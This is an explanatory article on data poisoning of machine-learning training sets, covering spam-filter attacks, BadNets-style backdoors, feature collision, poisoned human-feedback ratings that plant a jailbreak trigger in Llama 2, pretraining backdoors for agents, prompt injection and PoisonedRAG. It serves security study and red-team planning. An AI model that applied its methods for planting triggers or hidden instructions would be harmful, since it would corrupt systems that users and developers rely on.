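# Data poisoning of machine-learning training sets: how it works, when a red team tests for it, and how it is detected

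## What data poisoning is and how it differs from attacks on a finished model

Data poisoning is an attack that deliberately corrupts the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model makes errors or responds to a hidden signal. The attacker may add, change or remove examples, and doesn't need to alter the model directly, because it learns the bad behavior during the developer's own training. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines data poisoning as manipulation that leads standard learning procedures to "inadvertently optimize an adversarial objective".

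*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Researchers developed it against software that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Poisoning has become a more pressing problem since then because developers now train large models on text from the open web, where almost anyone can publish.

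### How a model learns, and what happens afterwards

Developers can build a spam filter by training a model on thousands of old emails rather than writing the sorting rules by hand. Each email and its label ("spam" or "legitimate") make one training example. The model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to guess the label of each example. A formula called the loss function measures how wrong the guesses are, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, the weights encode patterns that helped with the guessing, such as particular words or suspicious links, and the filter can classify emails that were not in the training set.

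A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, learns in a similar way but at a far greater scale and in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Nobody has to label this text, because the model usually learns by predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"), which the text already contains. Post-training then makes this base model useful. Developers may fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of exemplary answers to common requests. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, based on human ratings or on automatic checks for tasks such as mathematics and coding.

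After that, developers connect the model to other software (a chat window, content filters, web access) and release it. When people use the finished model, their questions and any web pages it reads are temporary input and don't change its weights. But many developers keep fine-tuning a model after release, and an email filter may retrain every week. Each round of training gives outsiders another chance to influence the training data.

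Attackers also have chances to poison data at the earlier stages. Pretraining data comes largely from the web, and Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may gather instructions and ratings for post-training from large numbers of people. A poisoned sample, a training example that the attacker controls, can therefore be a web page, an image, a dialogue or a rating.

### Three attacks on one email system

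Suppose a company runs the spam filter described above and retrains it weekly on all the mail it receives. The company also gives its staff a language-model assistant that summarises the inbox and can send messages. An attacker could attack this system in at least three ways, which differ in when the attacker acts and what they alter.

A poisoner acts before the filter's weekly retraining. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a company could send the company junk mail containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. The filter trains on these messages as spam and starts to count the names against any message that contains them, so the competitor's bid goes to the junk folder. This scenario comes from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 study of the SpamBayes filter by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues.

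An adversarial input is one that someone has altered so that a finished model misjudges it. For example, a scammer rewords a phishing message or changes an image in it until the existing filter lets it through, though a person would still recognize it as phishing. The attack doesn't change the filter's weights. Researchers also call this evasion. They often compute changes too small for a human to notice, but real attackers can use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

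Prompt injection targets the assistant. The attacker sends an email containing an instruction, perhaps hidden from the recipient, and the assistant follows it while summarising the inbox. It might forward private mail to an outside address. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this works because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and simply predicts the next token from everything before it. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate the problem entirely.

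| | Data poisoning | Adversarial input | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before or during training | After training | After training |
| What the attacker alters | The training data | The input the model judges | Text the language model reads |
| Do the weights change? | Yes | No | No |
| In the email system | Junk mail skews the next retraining | A disguised phishing message gets past the filter | An email gives orders to the assistant |

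Here, "prompt injection" means instructions that reach a model through outside sources such as web pages, files and tool descriptions. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack benchmarks, uses the term only in this sense and treats a user's own attempts to get around a model's safety rules as jailbreaking. The NIST taxonomy calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also recognises a "direct" kind, in which the user is the attacker.

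A single message can also serve two of these attacks. A phishing email that fools the filter today may be in the training set next week, and Nelson and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might design emails to do both. Such an email counts as poisoning because of its effect through training.

### What the attacker wants from poisoning

Some poisoners only want to make the model worse for everyone. Nelson and colleagues did this to the spam filter SpamBayes by sending it emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. After training on these emails as spam, the filter rated normal mail as more likely to be spam. With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless to most people.

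That is a poison rate (the share of the training data that is poisoned) of about 1%, counted by messages. A poison rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is clear. Here, the rate is much higher when counted by tokens, because the attack emails were very long. In one version, 204 of them made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original dataset, or roughly 86% of all the tokens.

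Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, is a more recent attempt at general damage. It asks website owners to hide links to corrupted training data where AI companies' web crawlers will find them. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. It was unclear at the time how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

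Other attackers, like the contractor targeting a competitor's bid, want an error on particular inputs and would prefer everything else to keep working. Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the attack still changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

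The third aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when a particular signal is present. The signal is called the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is the payload. In BadNets (2017), the first backdoor poisoning attack, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Later work used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In text, a trigger can be a single token, a sentence or a writing style, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences. For a language model, the payload might be to drop its safety rules or to suggest insecure code.

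Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally on ordinary data, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A good trigger is also rare in everyday use, so users are unlikely to set it off by accident.

Researchers usually measure such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of triggered or attacked trials in which the model does what the attacker wants. If a tester sends a backdoored filter 200 phishing emails with the trigger and 180 get through, the rate is 90%. The tester also needs to know how many of the same emails would get through without the trigger, because if 170 would, the backdoor had very little effect.

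The attacker may or may not control the labels. In clean-label poisoning, every corrupted example has a label that looks correct. The attack on SpamBayes was of this kind, because the attack emails were spam and the filter trained on them as spam. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared database but antivirus software assigns the labels. Checking labels for mistakes would not catch either attack.

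### The NIST taxonomy and threat models

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 gives security teams a shared vocabulary for all these attacks. It covers predictive systems, such as spam filters, and generative ones, such as chatbots, and it sorts attacks along four main lines:

- **Stage:** whether the attack happens during training or after deployment.
- **Goal:** whether the attacker wants to make the system unusable (an availability breakdown), make it produce outputs that serve the attacker (an integrity violation) or extract private information (a privacy compromise). For generative systems there is a fourth goal, getting around restrictions on misuse.
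- **Access:** what the attacker can control or reach, such as the training data, the labels, the model's weights, the inputs it judges or the documents it reads.
- **Knowledge:** how much the attacker knows about the system, from everything (white-box) to almost nothing (black-box), with grey-box attacks in between.

Data poisoning requires some control over training data, whereas prompt injection, as the term is used here, requires control over a resource the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Backdoor poisoning is unusual because the attacker typically needs access to both the training data, to plant the backdoor, and the model's later inputs, to present the trigger. The taxonomy has a separate category, model poisoning, for attackers who tamper directly with a model's weights. A company that downloads a sabotaged model could end up with a backdoor even if its own training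 data is clean.

Older papers do not always use these categories the same way. Nelson and colleagues called their attack on a single email an availability attack because it blocked legitimate mail, whereas NIST counts targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. Comparing what two attacks did is therefore safer than comparing their labels. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance. NIST has said it plans to update the taxonomy every year, but the March 2025 edition from Vassilev and colleagues was still current in early December 2026.

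These categories also help in writing a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, and what they can reach and know. In Nelson and colleagues' threat model, the attacker could send emails that the filter would later train on and could write anything in the body, but could not freely choose the headers or get an attack email labelled as legitimate. The attacker's knowledge ranged from only the victim's language to the exact text of a future email. A red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, needs a threat model before it starts, because otherwise a successful attack may only show what an unrealistically powerful attacker could do.

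### Other things people call poisoning

Many people now use "poisoning" for attacks that don't alter the training data. Some chatbots look up documents in a collection before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant a false or manipulative document in that collection, which researchers often call knowledge base poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a technique of indirect prompt injection, because the model reads the document when answering a question and its weights do not change.

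The same goes for an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When someone clicked the button, their assistant received a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies and called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists the technique as "Memory Poisoning" (Help Net Security, *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*).

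False AI search summaries can also be mistaken for evidence of poisoned training data. A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A search summary normally draws on pages it has just retrieved, so the model most likely read the false claim there, and the episode is weak evidence that the group had changed what any model learned in training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses the term "data poisoning" even more loosely, applying it to a user who gradually steers a conversation towards harmful requests.

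The word "poisoning" has spread to planted documents and memories because they can sit unnoticed and affect many later answers, much as a poisoned training example can. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes prompt injection as transient and data poisoning as persistent, which oversimplifies the difference for assistants with a memory. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software security organisation OWASP, describes an attack on the coding assistant Claude Code as "persistent prompt injection".

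The two problems need different repairs. Deleting a bad document or memory keeps the model from reading it again, but deleting a poisoned example after training does not change the weights. A stored bad document or memory can also become poisoned training data if a developer later trains a model on it. From here on, "poisoning" on its own means the corruption of training data, and "poisoned run-time content" means corrupted search results, document collections and memories.

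## How corrupted examples change what a model learns

A very small classifier can show how poisoning works. Suppose it sorts items into class A or class B by a single number. The developer's program trains it by averaging the examples in each class and setting a threshold midway between the two averages. If 100 A-examples average 2 and 100 B-examples average 8, the threshold is 5, and the classifier labels anything below it A.

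An attacker now adds ten points with the value 24, all labelled A. The 110 A-examples add up to 200 + 240 = 440, so their average rises from 2 to 4 and the threshold moves from 5 to 6. The training program still runs as its developer intended, but the model now classifies inputs between 5 and 6 as A instead of B.

The poison rate here is 10 in 210 examples, or about 4.8%. The damage depends on how many real inputs lie between 5 and 6. If both classes are equally common and their values follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5, the clean classifier gets 2.3% of inputs wrong and the poisoned one gets 4.8% wrong. The extra errors all fall on class B, where the error rate rises from 2.3% to 9.1%, while the error rate for class A falls.

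The attacker had other ways to get the same threshold. A single point with the value 204 would be enough, but anyone who looked at the data would notice it. If the developer throws out values above 10, the attacker needs 34 points with the value 10. Ten typical B-examples (value 8) with the wrong label would move the threshold only to about 5.3. So the attacker has to balance the number of poisoned points against how odd they look and how far they move the threshold.

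### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Finding the best poison is harder for a real model, because the attacker's examples affect its behaviour only through training. To compare two sets of poison, the attacker has to work out which model each would produce and then judge those models. Researchers call this a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put it in a general form:

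choose D to minimise R(θ̂(D)) + E(D, D₀),

where θ̂(D) is the θ that minimises the training loss on D.

D₀ is the original training data and D is the attacker's version of it. θ stands for all the model's weights, and θ̂(D) for the weights that training on D produces. R is the attacker's risk, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. E is the attacker's effort, which grows with the changes to the data. For a backdoor, R could be the share of triggered inputs on which the payload fails to appear. For an attacker who wants general damage, R could be the model's accuracy on clean data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes a search for poison that maximises a neural network's error on untainted examples.

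Two-level problems are generally very hard to solve exactly, so Mei and Zhu concentrated on simpler learners, for which calculus can be used to work out how the trained weights respond to a small change in an example. Their method changes the data slightly in the direction that most helps the attacker, retrains the model and repeats. It assumes the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which Mei and Zhu acknowledged is a strong assumption.

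In one experiment, researchers attacked a wine-quality classifier, trained on 1,600 wines, to make alcohol appear to be the only feature that mattered. The optimised attack required an effort of 370 on their scale, compared with 515 for a simple method that reached the same goal.

Another experiment used the number of days Lake Mendota, in the US Midwest, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line through the 101 real values slopes down by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by changing some of the values. The lowest-effort attack changed the values for nearly all the years when Mei and Zhu defined effort as the sum of the squared changes, but only one year's value when they used the sum of the absolute changes. The number of values an attacker changes to reach the same goal can therefore depend on how effort is measured.

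### How far the weights move

For small amounts of poison there is a shortcut that avoids retraining. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give it for a model that trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned data:

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · g

- **ε** is the poison rate of the mixture.
- **θ(0)** is the set of weights that clean training produces, and **θ(ε)** is the set that training on the mixture produces.
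- **g** is the gradient of the loss on the poison minus the gradient of the loss on the clean data, both at θ(0). A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Clean training ends where the clean gradient is zero, so g is simply the pull of the poison.
- **H** is the Hessian of the clean loss, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around θ(0). **H⁻¹** is its inverse, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.
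- The **minus sign** is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

The threshold example fits this formula. The average of the A-examples minimises half the mean squared distance to them. At the clean average of 2, the clean gradient is 0 and the curvature H is 1. A poisoned point at 24 has a gradient of 2 − 24 = −22. Ten of the 110 A-examples are poisoned, so ε is 1/11 and the average moves by −(1/11) × 1 × (−22) = 2, which matches the shift from 2 to 4 found earlier. The match is exact only because the loss is simple. For a neural network, the formula is an approximation that requires a small ε and a clean model that has settled at a well-defined minimum.

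According to the formula, poison changes a model most when it pulls hard on weights that the clean data barely constrains. This may be one reason backdoors are fairly easy to plant. If the clean data contains almost no examples with the trigger, little in it counteracts what the model learns about the trigger from the poison.

### Wrong labels and support vector machines

The simplest form of poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker gives ordinary examples the wrong labels. This requires no knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues caution that degrading a whole model this way may take a large percentage of poisoned samples. Attackers can make the attack more effective by choosing which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an algorithm by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that most increase a classifier's error.

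Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, altered the example as well as the label. A support vector machine is a classifier trained to separate two classes with a boundary that has a wide margin on both sides. Examples far from the boundary on the correct side don't affect its position, so a poisoned point has to land on the margin or on the wrong side of it to move the boundary.

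Their attack copies an example from one class and gives the copy the label of the other. It trains the classifier with the copy included, calculates which small change to the copy would most increase the loss on a separate set of examples, and makes that change. It repeats the training and the change until the loss no longer rises by much.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. A single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with an image whose label had been flipped, and optimising that image did far more harm than flipping the label alone. In the 7-against-1 test, the attack straightened the lower part of a 7 until it looked more like a 1.

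These figures come from individual runs on a tiny training set, and the results varied a lot when Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with other samples. They also assumed the attacker knew the training data. They called this assumption generally unrealistic but pointed out that an attacker could use a similar dataset instead.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

A routine accuracy test will reveal an attack that raises the error rate from 5% to 15%. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a poisoned model can pass such tests. The training set contained the untouched originals as well as relabelled copies with the trigger added. The originals train the model to give the right answer when there is no trigger, and the copies train it to give a different answer when there is one. To get a low loss on both, the model has to learn to detect the trigger.

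For handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner. Gu and colleagues tested the single pixel with all 90 pairings of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to produce the attacker's answer. They also added stickers to images of US road signs. With each of three sticker designs, the model read more than 90% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of a clean model's. It also identified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

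The digit classifier developed first-layer filters that detected the trigger. In the road-sign model, three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the sticker was present.

The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the training, because the victim had outsourced it. Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the training settings to make the digit attacks work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker could only add a few samples to the training set of a face recognition system, and knew neither the model nor the rest of the data.

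One of their methods used a single photograph as the trigger. The attacker adds slightly noisy copies of their own photo, labelled with the name of someone who has access to a building, and the system then takes the attacker for that person. Five copies were enough. Another method used a pattern that anyone could wear or display, which the attacker mixes into other people's faces:

poisoned image = α × pattern + (1 − α) × face

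The number α sets how visible the pattern is. The attacker can keep α low in the training data, where a reviewer might notice the pattern, and raise it for the attack. Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into 57 training images with α = 0.2. When they presented faces with the sunglasses fully visible, the system classified more than 90% of them as the target person. They also got backdoors to work with real objects in front of a camera.

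The dataset had around 600,000 images, so the 57 poisoned ones were less than 0.01% of it. But it covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 470 images per person on average, and all 57 poisoned images were labeled with the same person's name. They could easily have been a tenth of the training images with that name. For an attack on one class, the poisoned share of that class is more informative than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

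### Correct labels and hidden similarity

Both of these backdoor attacks put false labels on images, so a reviewer who checked the labels might catch them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack, known as feature collision, that needs no false labels. In a neural network, the earlier layers convert an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer uses those features to classify the image. The attack works because two images that look completely different to a person can have almost the same features.

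The attacker picks a target image t that the model will see after training, such as a certain photo of a fish, and wants the model to call it a dog. They also pick an ordinary photo of a dog, the base image b. Then they compute the poisoned image p:

p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes from x, and the double bars measure distance. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the fish's. The second keeps the poison looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A reviewer sees a dog and labels it as one. During training, the last layer shifts its boundary to classify the poison as a dog, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up classified as a dog too. The attacker never alters the fish photo or adds it to the training set, and needs no trigger.

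Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that another developer had already trained. They froze every layer except the last, which they retrained on 1,800 photos of dogs and fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, and one poisoned image was enough each time. Overall accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 points. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. It used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example with much the same calculation as the weight-shift formula above.

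The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. The attack became much harder when Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train. Changes in the early layers then moved the poisoned image's features back among those of its own class, but didn't move the target's features with them. The researchers needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, and still succeeded at most 60% of the time.

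The attacker also has to know f, or something close to it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the model. But different networks compute different features, so poison made for one may not collide with the target in another. The paper's remedy is to compute the poison against several networks at once.

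The clean-label attack on SpamBayes didn't need such mathematics, because anyone can follow how that filter counts words. Feature collision has a similar effect on models whose features people can't easily interpret.

### Poisoned preference ratings

Attackers can also target the human ratings used in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Poisoned ratings must therefore change the reward model's scores before they can affect the chatbot.

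Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who is one of the people rating a model's answers. The attacker writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret word to each and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public set of ratings and using it to train versions of Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

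The reward model was easy to poison. With the secret word in the prompt, it originally scored the safer answer higher 75% of the time. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the ratings, this fell to 44%, which is below the 50% expected by chance, so the model already slightly favoured harmful answers. With 4% of the ratings poisoned, it fell to about 30%. Without the secret word, the model stayed about as accurate as before, even with 10% poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

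Getting the backdoor into the chatbot required poisoning more of the ratings, around 5%. At this stage the attacker's prompts are still in use, but the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can't supply a harmful answer for it to imitate. The attack also depended on the developer using the same prompts in both rounds of training. Fewer poisoned ratings were enough when the model trained for longer or when the backdoor covered just one harmful topic.

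The resulting backdoor is very general. Rando and Tramèr found that the secret word worked on prompts that were not in the training data, while earlier attacks on fine-tuning datasets had mostly affected particular topics or phrases.

### Showing a behaviour or stating it as a fact

Pretraining text has no labels or ratings to falsify, so an attacker can influence the model only through the text's content. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this for an AI agent that runs commands on a computer.

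The more traditional way is to demonstrate the behaviour. The poisoned document looks like the record of a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the payload. From many such documents, the model learns that the payload tends to follow the trigger. The backdoor should later work in similar conversations, but developers mark the turns with their own formatting, which the attacker doesn't know. Hu and colleagues therefore used a variety of public formats, hoping that the pattern would carry over.

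An attacker can instead state the behaviour as a fact, by mentioning in ordinary prose, such as a technical note or a forum answer, that the trigger calls for a certain action. This relies on the model's ability to read information in one form and use it in another, just as it can answer a geography question after reading an encyclopaedia. Hu and colleagues reason that clean post-training may teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting the false belief. The poisoned documents contain no conversation, so they also lack the conversational formatting that a filter could look for.

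In their experiments, stated rules worked better than demonstrations in most configurations. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the opposite for a protective method that trains models on documents tying unsafe behaviour to a special marker. Examples of the behaviour reduced misalignment more than descriptions of it did, but the examples contained nearly twice as many tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

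### How general damage grows with the poison rate

The weight-shift formula also leads to a prediction about how much worse a model gets overall. Clean training ends at the bottom of a valley in the loss. A small step away from the bottom hardly raises the loss, and a step twice as long raises it about four times as much. The weights move in proportion to the poison rate, so the damage should grow with its square. Halder and colleagues write this as:

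damage ≈ (ε²/2) · gᵀ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ g

G is the curvature of the loss on the clean test data, and gᵀ is g written as a row so that the product is a single number. The threshold classifier also behaves this way. One poisoned point with the value 24 raises its error rate by about 0.03 percentage points, and two raise it by about 0.11.

The effect on a single chosen input can be much larger. One poisoned point moves the threshold from 5 to about 5.11, which is enough to change the classification of an input at 5.05. An attacker with a specific target can therefore succeed while barely changing the overall error rate.

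Halder and colleagues tested the prediction by pretraining language models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text. They inserted poisoned chats in which the user's message contained a fixed string of symbols and the reply was either gibberish or a passage in French. They measured the poison rate by tokens. For each poisoned model, they also trained a clean control with the same design, amount of training and schedule, and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

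The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and the constant C changed with model size and during training. The exponent matters a great deal at low poison rates. A tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage a hundredfold if a is 2, but only about 32-fold if a is 1.5.

These results concern general quality. The poisoned chats contained a possible trigger, but the published curves use only clean text, so they don't show whether the trigger worked. A backdoor could be fully effective even if the model's perplexity had hardly changed.

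Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent cannot arise if the loss depends smoothly on the poison rate around a well-defined minimum. Something in the training must therefore break this smoothness, and they suggest heavy-tailed data. In such data, extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter, as with personal wealth. Much of what a model needs to learn may then be in rare examples.

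Suppose that training limits the influence of extreme examples with a cutoff, τ. A higher cutoff keeps more of the real information in the rare examples but also lets the poison pull harder. If the lost information shrinks as τ^(−β) and the pull of the poison grows as τ^γ, the best cutoff depends on how much poison there is. When the cutoff adapts in this way, the damage grows with the exponent

a = 2β / (β + γ).

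For example, a is 1.5 when β = 3 and γ = 1. The exponent approaches 2 again as β becomes very large, which means the data has few extreme values.

This has been worked out in full for a simplified regression model in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). The exponent depends on how many examples contain each feature. If only a few do, a single poisoned example can ruin what the model learns about that feature, and the exponent is q/(q + 2). If plenty do, they dilute the poison, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, and computer simulations agreed with both.

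The link to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training acts as the cutoff, because a model quickly learns the directions in which the loss is steep and has only partly learned the flat ones when training stops. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found a heavy-tailed spread of curvatures, as this explanation requires. But the power law would appear only if training lasted about the right length of time, and they assume that their runs happened to do so. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do and say that low rates need further experiments, so the fitted curves are not yet a sound basis for estimating the damage from very small amounts of poison.

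## Choosing between poisoning, prompt injection and adversarial inputs

A red team rarely has time to test every attack on a system, so it has to choose which to try first. The choice depends mostly on what a realistic attacker wants, what they can reach and when. For example, an attacker who can only send an email tomorrow can't poison a model that was trained last year. Rewording their own mail also won't help an attacker who wants a filter to block a competitor's mail.

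*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the harm. The Microsoft team asks what could go wrong for people, given what the system can do and where it is used, and then works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. For example, the same language model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing.

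### What an attacker can reach

The team then lists the ways into the system. Five questions cover most of them:

- What data do the developers train the system on, and who can add to it?
- How often do they retrain it?
- What text from outsiders does it read in use?
- What tools can it call, and with whose permissions?
- Who controls the raw inputs it judges, such as emails or photos?

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public testing guide, lists retrieved documents, tool output and messages from other AI agents as text from outsiders, along with users' messages. If a team did not test any one of these sources, the guide advises reporting that as a finding rather than assuming the source is safe.

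The list should also separate text the model trains on from text it only reads. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, describes how one user could use either to affect the answers other users get. An attacker might submit false ratings to a chatbot that keeps training on ratings, or post a comment in a forum thread that a chatbot summarises for other people.

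### Questions that narrow the choice

A red team can drop poisoning from its attack tests if the attacker can't change the data before the next training run. If the developer retrains every week on data from the public, the attacker needs to wait only a few days. For a large language model, the wait could be many months, and the attacker may not know whether the developer will use the planted text.

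**Does the effect have to last, or reach other people?** An adversarial input changes only how the model handles the input that the attacker alters. The contractor who wanted to block a competitor's bid did not write the competitor's email, so they had to change the filter. Prompt injection can reach other people, but only when their assistant reads the attacker's text.

The choice depends partly on whether the attacker can see the result and try again. A scammer using adversarial inputs can open an account with the target's email provider, send phishing messages to it and see within seconds which ones get through. A poisoner gets only one try per training run and may never find out if it worked.

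Retries make even a low success rate dangerous. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 AI models. The attacks worked in 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, and in 8.5% against the least resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 139 tries for a 50% chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.5 and 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attempts are not independent, and some tasks were much harder to hijack than others. But successes kept coming at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

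**The choice depends partly on how soon the attack must work, how much effort it takes, and what evidence it leaves.** Run-time attacks can take almost no effort. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), a report on Google's AI red team, describes a hypothetical email service that uses a language model to detect phishing. A scammer adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling the model to classify the message as legitimate. The scammer loses nothing if this fails, because the victim can't see the paragraph. But the text stays in the email, where an investigator can find it. Poisoning suits a patient attacker who cares more about staying hidden, because a few bad examples among millions are hard to find and the attacker may have left long before the model misbehaves.

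The team can drop the attacks that no realistic attacker could carry out, then rank the rest by how much harm they could do, how likely they are to succeed and how much a test would cost. Poisoning tests should start early even if they rank lower, because they require training runs.

The table compares the options and adds a column for poisoned run-time content, which falls between poisoning and ordinary prompt injection. The values are typical, and a particular system may differ.

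| | Data poisoning | Poisoned run-time content | Prompt injection | Adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | A way to add or change training examples | A way to add documents, or to get an assistant to save a memory | Any text the model will read | Control of the raw input |
| Delay | Until the next training run and release | Until a related question comes up | Almost none once the model reads the text | Almost none |
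| Persistence | Until the developer replaces the weights | Until someone deletes the document or memory | Usually one task or conversation | One input, but the trick may work again |
| Reach | Potentially every user | Everyone who asks a related question, or one user in the case of a memory | People whose assistant reads the text | People who rely on that one judgement |
| Certainty for the attacker | Low, with little feedback | Depends on retrieval as well as the model | Varies greatly by model and task | High if they can see results and retry |
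| Cost of testing | High: needs training runs and clean models for comparison | Low to moderate: needs a copy of the document collection or memory | Low | Low for simple tricks, higher for computed ones |
| Detection | Hard, because ordinary tests can look normal | Easier, because the planted text is still there | Possible from logs of text and actions | Possible if the operator keeps the inputs |
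| Repair | Clean the data and retrain | Delete the text and any stored copies | Restrict tools and add filters, with no complete fix | Retrain or add other checks |

### Planted documents

In a chatbot with document retrieval, a program called a retriever first finds the texts most similar to the question, and the language model then writes an answer from them. A planted document therefore has to both get retrieved and change the answer.

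*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack built around these two conditions. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then writes a text in two parts. One part contains false information that would lead the model to give that answer. The other makes the whole text similar enough to the question for the retriever to select it. The attacker doesn't need to see the other documents or try out the language model. The text also doesn't need to contain instructions, which a prompt-injection filter might catch.

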